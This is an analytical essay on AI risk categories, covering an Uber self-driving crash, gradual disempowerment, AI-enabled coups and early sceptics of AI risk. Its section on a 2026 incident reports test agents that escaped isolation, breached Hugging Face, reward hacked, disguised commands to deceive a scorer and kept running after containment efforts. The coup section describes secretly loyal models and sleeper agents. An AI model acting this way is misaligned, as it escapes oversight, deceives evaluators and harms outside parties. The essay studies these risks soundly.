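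A risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if the people involved were more careful or kinder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare looking for structural causes to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the snow moving. Suppose AI makes it much easier for one country to track another's nuclear submarines. The second country may fear losing its deterrent and so escalate first in a crisis. Nobody has misused AI, no system has malfunctioned, and the war might not involve any AI.

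They also mention job losses as a structural risk. If an employer replaces clerks with software that works perfectly, the job losses result from neither an accident nor misuse in any ordinary sense.

Some AI safety researchers dislike the word "accident" because it seems to excuse people. David Krueger objected to it in the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, and a commenter took his point to be that a catastrophe could easily come from negligence, which is neither innocent nor deliberate. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah is right about how people talk about products. An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether or not somebody should have prevented it.

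Later classifications mostly keep three categories but change their names:

| Source | Deliberate harm | A system behaves in unintended ways | Effects on society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structural risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks |

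The *International AI Safety Report* lists two kinds of malfunction: unreliability, as when a chatbot invents a fact, and loss of control. It therefore treats loss of control, the most feared outcome, as an extreme case in the same category as everyday errors. It puts effects on employment under systemic risks, along with threats to people's ability to make their own decisions. The two popular fears therefore fall into different categories, which is one reason a specialist in one may know little about the other.

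No classification of the risks is tidy. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an "amplifier" that can make any risk worse, rather than as a separate category. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit into a single category. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses reports of real incidents to identify six mechanisms. The three intentional ones include "harm by design", where the system does the damage its makers built it to do. The unintentional ones include failures of the AI and of the people who were supposed to supervise it.

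The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" to mean the effects of widespread AI on society and the economy, while the European Union's AI Act uses it to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the Act's list of such risks includes cyberattacks, disinformation, major accidents in critical sectors, and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list also includes problems of control and alignment, and models that copy themselves.

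The list is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before a European law's binding articles, and it shows only what legislators thought worth guarding against. Constantin therefore goes too far in writing that Europe has settled the argument about whether loss of control belongs with more ordinary risks. But the list does mean that European regulators don't have to choose between accidents in power stations and loss of control before they start work.

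### Near-term and long-term risk

Researchers have also divided the risks by time. In the 2010s, "near-term" usually referred to problems such as bias, privacy and the safety of systems already in use, and "long-term" to AGI and superintelligence. Different people worked on the two sets of problems, and each group often thought the other was wasting its time.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, tried to bring the two groups together in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that both groups needed much of the same knowledge, and that the laws, standards and habits people adopt for present systems will affect how well they cope with later ones. For example, a method for finding out why a program made a decision could help someone who was refused a bank loan, as well as someone who needs to know whether a far more capable system is telling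 the truth.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought the terms themselves were the trouble. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they argued that people who use them are mixing four separate questions. *Capability* is about whether the problem involves AI that exists or AI that is much more advanced. *Impact* is about when the harm would occur, *certainty* about how well researchers understand it, and *extremity* about how large it would be. The answers often don't line up:

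| Problem | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing AI | Now | Documented cases | Serious for the people it rejects |
| Surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent | Existing AI, or slightly better | Over decades | Some evidence | Existential |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Far more advanced AI | Perhaps within a few years | Mostly argument | Existential |

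The surveillance example is near-term by one test and long-term by another. The word "long-term" also no longer describes AI takeover well. Under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, superintelligence could arrive before the courts have finished with today's cases about biased software.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a slow series of present harms might end in an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, which is a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an *accumulative* one, which comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, poor security and economic disruption. Each harm weakens the institutions that help a society recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

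If an accumulative catastrophe is possible, someone who works on disinformation may also be reducing existential risk. The weakest part of the idea is the claim that the damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, so Kasirzadeh's argument needs a reason why they could not recover from these harms between shocks. The idea is also hard to test early, because the first steps towards such a catastrophe would look like ordinary trouble. The weak points of the argument for a decisive catastrophe are its four premises about takeover.

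There is still a good case for separating the risks from which people could not recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the fault. That method would fail for AI if the first serious accident killed everyone or left nobody able to correct the fault.

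A small yearly risk of an irrecoverable accident adds up if nobody reduces it. A 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Recoverable accidents tend to become rarer as people learn from them, but people would have to make an irrecoverable one less likely without having seen it happen. They would have to rely on theory, experiments and near misses, which are weaker evidence than a record of real disasters.

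The remedies can also differ. Auditing a bank's software can make its lending fairer, but preventing an AI takeover may require something else, such as a method for switching off a superintelligence. People whom AI harms today also deserve help regardless of anyone's forecast. It is more useful to divide the risks by whether people can repair the harm afterwards than by whether they are "near-term" or "long-term", because some irreparable harm might come soon, or from systems that already exist.

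### A fatal crash in Arizona

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a typical accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

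Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineers would have helped, but that the pressure on the engineers was also a cause. They think safety in such cases depends on regulators and courts as well as technology, because rules that bind every company let engineers be careful without their company falling behind its competitors.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found more causes in its 2019 report. The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing. So the first commentators were partly right about the technology. The board named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to pay attention while watching a television programme on a phone, and it criticised Uber for poor supervision and a weak safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but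 not the company.

One death therefore involved a technical failure, a failure of human supervision and a structural pressure, with only misuse absent. Each explanation suggests a different remedy: better software, stricter monitoring of drivers or new laws. The structural explanation is the easiest to overlook and probably the most widely useful, but it can't fully explain the death, because other companies were testing self-driving cars under similar pressure and theirs had not killed a pedestrian.

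### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and mostly from each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

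They obtained a limited amount of private data and did not affect OpenAI's customers or products. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judges that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

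OpenAI had asked its models to attack practice targets, but they attacked Hugging Face, a real company. Almost nobody calls this misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

They did so largely because of reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked.

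Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, although in July it seemed that they had stolen answers to get a better score. They had read about a stricter version of the test, and their written reasoning shows them trying to pass, honestly or by deception, a check that OpenAI was not using. According to Cotra, one of the outside investigators, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to undermine the scorer. The attack did not improve their scores.

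#### Bad engineering

Several critics blame the incident on carelessness at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She told Booth that OpenAI never fully sealed the test environment, because it let the models connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, which she used to audit, often have no physical connection to the internet.

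Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped "because someone left the door open", and that talk of unstoppable machines flatters the company that failed to stop them.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the missed warnings in order. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet on 26 May but did not shut anything down. After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A more serious alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. The company found the last running copy of one of the models on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

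That record is damning, and OpenAI's own account supports much of it. The company concedes that the managers who handled the alert of 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what the messages meant. Better communication inside OpenAI might well have prevented the attack.

But bad engineering only explains why the agents succeeded, and doesn't explain why they tried. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a model has no intent of its own and that its outputs result from human decisions. They are right that OpenAI is responsible for what its systems did, but a company can be fully responsible for behavior it neither wanted nor foresaw. In that case, something has gone wrong with the system's training as well as its container. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the breach mainly as a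 security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies for hard tasks. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people describe the incident, but this conclusion doesn't make the company look good.

#### A normal accident

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that even flawless management could not prevent every serious failure. The essay compares the Hugging Face incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm led to the first emergency response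 team for computer security, and the essay expresses hope for something similar now.

The comparison with the worm is helpful, but "normal accident" is the wrong term if Khlaaf is right. Perrow used it for failures that good management cannot prevent, and OpenAI's management ignored two warnings. The term may fit the next incident better. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before, and that nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do."

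#### An early loss of control

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term loss of control for cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI regained control, so it did not lose control under that definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, uses a broader definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

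By that looser test, OpenAI lost control for a while. Its security team closed off the agents' known routes after 5 July, but by 8 July the agents had found new ones and were sending messages again. The team didn't know what it was facing, though, and a well-informed attempt to contain the agents might have worked. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were beyond control.

Cotra is much more alarmed. She writes that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the attack seems to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She had expected a few agents to escape separately, but she found hundreds dividing up the work, some giving up their own chance of success to help the group. About 7 per cent of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained commands disguised as other commands. She thinks that within about six months agents will probably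 be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that such an operation could recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work.

Her "50%" is an impression of how far the behaviour has come, not a probability. The agents' aims were also far from conquest. They disguised their commands to deceive an automatic scorer and, as Cotra acknowledges, were not trying very hard to hide from people. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough for people to risk losing control of them. Within eight months, however, agents had carried on a joint project for days without anyone's permission, which counts against that reassurance.

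Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-chairs the UN panel, identified three conditions for losing control of an AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. Khlaaf and Klonick focus on the environment and Cotra on the goals and abilities, but they are describing parts of the same event. It was an accident, since nobody intended it, and bad engineering let it happen. For some days it was also a small, recoverable loss of control. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is about neglected security. It is more concerned that present training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, a problem that stronger containment would not fix.

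Booth explains that the new AI safety laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This incident fell below those thresholds, so OpenAI could legally have kept quiet about it. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries.

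Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of companies' test environments, and liability for harm to outsiders. She points out that people can support these measures without believing in rogue AI. People who fear a takeover have an even stronger reason to want the incident reports, since near misses are the only real-world evidence they can hope to get before one happens.

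## How losing work could lead to losing control

Job losses could also lead to people losing control of their future, which links the fear for jobs to the fear of takeover. This could happen without an attack, an escape or any other incident that a company would have to report. States and businesses look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI supplied the labour, that need would weaken. People might then gradually lose influence, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted.

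Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, and his colleagues gave the argument its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
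3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. The losses could add up to permanent disempowerment, and possibly extinction.

The second premise is the least familiar. Nobody has seen a modern state that could do without its people, so it is hard to tell how much states treat people well because they need them and how much because of elections.

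### Wages, ownership and taxes

Most people get their income and their bargaining power from work. An employer who needs staff has to pay and listen to them, and a strike hurts the employer because the work stops. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, people would lose both their income and their bargaining power. Employment figures show no sign yet of AI reaching that point.

Workers would also lose the power to make decisions at work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how companies could hand those decisions to AI without meaning to give up control. Suppose a company's managers take a day to approve what a rival's AI approves in a second. The company loses business, so it automates the managers' work too. In time, its staff forget how to run the company without AI.

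This could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. A columnist who lets a chatbot shape her opinions as well as her sentences may write three times as much as her colleagues. If her editor rewards the extra output, the newspaper's opinions will drift towards the chatbot's.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, finds the economic step unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated, but he doesn't see why humanity as a whole would lose it.

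An invented example shows how much concentration his objection allows. Suppose 100 people share an income of 100 units. Wages make up 60 units, split equally. The other 40 come from capital, and ten people receive 70 per cent of that. The remaining ninety people get 66 units between them. If AI abolishes wages, triples total income and leaves ownership unchanged, the ninety get 90 units out of 300. Each of them is about a third richer, but their share of total income has fallen from 66 to 30 per cent. If total income only doubled, they would also be poorer, with 60 units between them.

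Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the paper added that someone who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. A population that lived entirely on shares and benefits would be in the pensioner's position.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also doubts that today's owners would keep up. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the wealth that industrialization created. But the aristocrats generally did not become destitute, so their case is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they end up poor.

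Redistribution would require a different tax system. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation strains their budgets mainly by shrinking what they can tax. Automating public services makes them cheaper, but in the paper's main scenario, more of this automation increases the strain in all but two countries. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who have lost their jobs.

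*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens' welfare. Acting early might help, but a later government without that reason could repeal the tax.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, the ideas and customs that people pass on. In the past, a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children weakened their society, so such beliefs tended to die out. If AI did the work, a society could stay rich while its people followed a ruinous belief. Davidson accepts this point.

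But he expects people to protect themselves as customers, because even if AI produces most films and articles, people with money will choose which ones to pay for. He expects those who choose badly to do visibly worse than their neighbours. Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He noted that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts for small payments influence American political debate despite having almost no economic power.

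One commenter on their exchange was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no equally witty writer took its side. AI could make wit plentiful, so even if defenders of human interests had only 1 per cent of the AI systems that make content, they might produce material as entertaining as their opponents' and win because people preferred the message. This is plausible if both sides can reach an audience, but less so if the richer side also owns the websites and controls what people see on them.

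### Votes and oil

A state needs people to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove both needs. Ordinary people had almost no say in government for most of history, and Duvenaud fears that democracy may be a brief exception.

But people without jobs can still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they turn out to vote. Defenders of the argument answer that elections depend on the economic and military importance of ordinary people. A government that ignores an election result risks strikes and soldiers siding with protesters, and AI could reduce both risks. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to grow old, so their influence is weak evidence of how people would fare in a society where hardly anyone works.

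Countries whose governments live on oil money are the nearest thing to a test, because those governments need less from their people. Political scientists call these countries *rentier states*. The *resource curse* is the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse than others. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, applies the idea to AI and argues that governments and companies that live on income from AI would have little financial reason to pay for people's schooling or health.

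Research on oil gives this some support. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) had found no such effect on democracy in data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign companies had been keeping. If they are right, it matters a great deal for democracy who collects the money from AI.

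Oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people, though. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly over $8,000 a head in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference largely by whether rulers feared a revolt. (*Position* lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is false.)

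Norway had a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from the proceeds. Other research suggests that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This supports the objection about votes, at least for the United States and Europe, but offers little reassurance to people in China. Critics of *The Intelligence Curse* also object that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute their different outcomes to their resources.

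The comparison with oil overstates the danger of AI in one respect. Oil brings a government new income, whereas AI replaces workers who now pay much of its tax. Until governments learn to tax AI instead, they have a strong financial reason to keep people in work.

In other respects, the comparison with oil understates the danger of AI. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler develops other industries. A ruler with oil also still needs soldiers and engineers, whereas AI might replace them too.

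The worry also appears outside AI safety research. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that rulers in some countries may decide people are unimportant once they are no longer needed for production. It recommends making AI tools cheap and training as many people as possible to understand them. These measures would preserve people's bargaining power as long as a person with AI could produce more than AI alone.

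### How the losses reinforce one another

Each loss could make the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue and defence will hesitate to restrain them. Voters who want to tax AI would have to win an election in which AI wrote most of the political messages. Kulveit and colleagues are especially worried that people will come to believe they should hand AI as much power as they can as quickly as possible.

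Davidson asks why the three systems, which start out serving people, would not keep each other doing so. Wealthy citizens could buy honest information, and informed citizens could vote to protect their wealth. Nobody has measured whether this effect is stronger than the opposite one, so the argument shows that a downward spiral is possible but not that it is likely.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the related criticism that Kulveit's scenario and Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back. They may even act on what they expect from AI before it arrives, as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

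The growing opposition to data centres in 2026 fits Jedlička's view, but he shows only that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. The Luddites resisted and failed, and a strike loses its force once machines can do the strikers' work.

### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly, so he expected AI to make it much easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce *reported* crime than to prevent crime. Law enforcement may end up suppressing complaints, and companies may profit by manipulating customers.

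People will correct some of these failures at first, but the corrections will eventually become too complicated to make without AI that also pursues measurable targets. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and doubted that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

He also described "going out with a bang", a form of treacherous turn. Systems that seek influence would stay useful until a war, a disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation.

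In both of Christiano's stories, AI systems pursue something other than what people really want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough, because the institutions that use the systems can cause a loss of control even if the systems do as they are told.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Davidson disagrees with them most strongly about alignment. He thinks an aligned AI could tell its users the truth about where their choices were leading and represent their political interests. By his count, only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and countries, and they could ask aligned AIs what was coming and agree to prevent it. He guesses that everybody losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

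He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. While people were gradually losing influence, millions of AI systems could be doing alignment research. They would either make real progress or sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be the more familiar one of an AI takeover.

Kulveit answered that it matters whom the systems are aligned to. He expects a government's AI to serve the institution, as he thinks the person at the top often does. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can no longer spend customs revenue as medieval kings could.

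A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. This history is closer to a violent takeover followed by surrenders than to a gradual decline. It still supports Kulveit on the narrower point that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

Another defender of the argument pointed out that a bad bargain can still be tempting when an aligned AI describes it truthfully. The AI might offer a president a more powerful successor AI that has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and a president who feared a rival might accept. If leaders took the same gamble ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

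Davidson tried to write the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about 20 AI companies competing for customers who preferred flattery to truth and who came to think AI systems deserved a growing share of the world's wealth. He still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely.

### Slow adoption and permanent loss

Companies often adopt new technology slowly, as they have in call centres. Davidson argues that most of the work on a gradual problem can wait, because people will have time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. This is a good reason to give it lower priority than dangers that may leave no time to react. But slow adoption only delays the loss of influence. Christiano expected that a country that stopped to think would quickly fall behind its rivals, economically and militarily.

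*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI would permanently disempower people only if they also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. A city depends on its water company, for example, but its council can replace the managers, and the dependence would become dangerous if nobody could.

### Seizing power with AI labour

Someone might also deliberately exploit the declining need for people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state. A president who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with obedient machines might start by demanding that government AI put presidential orders first, and present the demand as a way to make government more efficient.

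The head of an AI company could take control secretly. After replacing most of the staff with obedient AI, the head could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

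A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons or break into military systems. It might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

Afterwards, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the supporters who had helped. Dictators have always had to keep some people satisfied, if only their generals, but this ruler would not have to satisfy anyone.

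None of this requires misaligned AI, since developers could align a system to one person. But if alignment had failed without anyone noticing, the system might help with the coup and later take power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI in order to seize power and could not easily use people to monitor it.

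Forethought concedes that these plans require AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and that armies will be cautious about using it. A coup would also be harder if several companies had equally capable AI than if one company dominated. But a war or an arms race could push an army to buy robots before anyone had decided whether the robots should obey the law or the head of state.

Particular people carry out a coup, so governments can take precautions against it that would do little to stop a gradual decline. Forethought wants developers to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and to train AI to refuse to help with coups. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that nobody controls enough of it to seize power. It says these rules must be in force before AI can give plotters much help, because a leader who was already close to taking power could remove many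 of them.

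## Prominent people who dismissed the danger, and the replies they received

Critics of the argument that AI could take over include some of the people who built modern AI, and they reject different parts of it. Some think dangerous machines are too far away to worry about, others think software has no will of its own, and others think ordinary engineering will keep AI safe. A few doubt that AI can keep improving itself, or that people would die out even if it took over. The argument fails if critics are right about any one of its premises. But most of these objections do not rule out a coup by people, since the plotters in Forethought's scenario need only obedient AI.

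### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and helped start Google's AI research team before he moved to Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years people may have colonised and polluted Mars, he said, but nobody can do anything useful about that now.

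Ng had a technical reason for thinking that human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. He was probably right, since language models still need far more text than any person reads. But they now translate well, so a machine that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if its makers can afford enough text and computers.

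Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016, the day after a Google program won the first game of its match against a Go champion. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he didn't object to other people starting committees on killer robots, but he didn't want to sit on one. He was much more worried about jobs. He expected AI to replace some within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study.

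Stuart Russell replied to Ng in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start worrying depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the trouble will come. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the forty-ninth year to start work. Russell also thought Ng's Mars analogy was wrong. Because AI companies are trying to build human-level AI, he compared them to people who plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

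MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) argues that AGI being 200 years away would be no comfort if *safe* AGI were 250 years away.

In 2015 the sceptics and the believers were closer than they sounded. Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, joked in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that both sides thought a few bright people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic, but the sceptics stressed not panicking while the believers stressed starting work. Ng's remark about committees fits the joke.

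The gap has widened because forecast timelines have shortened. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, while the AI Futures Project now thinks AI may well outperform top experts before 2028. Such forecasts may well be wrong, but they would have to be off by centuries for the Mars comparison to work.

### The survey of AAAI Fellows

The best-documented dispute over when human-level AI would arrive began with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He complained that Nick Bostrom's main source on the timing was a set of opinion surveys, and he arranged his own survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and important work in the field.

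According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the anonymous survey had a single question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them replied:

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

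Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. Russell was one of the 54 Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than most of the experts he had surveyed. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni's survey figures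 would have equally supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

They were right about this. A woman of 30 can expect to retire in more than 25 years and still pay into a pension.

Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom *had* asked about the threat. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed several groups, including the 100 most cited authors in AI. This group's median answers gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. More than half of those who replied thought there was at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", the latter meaning an existential catastrophe.

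Only 29 of the 100 people surveyed replied, and people who find a subject alarming may be more willing to answer questions about it. "On balance bad" also covers outcomes far milder than extinction. The survey is good evidence that worry was not confined to outsiders like Hawking and Musk, but we can learn little from it about how many leading researchers feared extinction.

Etzioni had also argued that people who predict doom forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, since an engineer who studies meltdowns in nuclear power stations has not forgotten that electricity is useful. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. This example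 doesn't prove Etzioni wrong, but it does show that experts may get very little warning of a breakthrough.

Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologised for quoting an unnamed Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed their agreement that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell", without defending the inference from "far away" to "not a threat".

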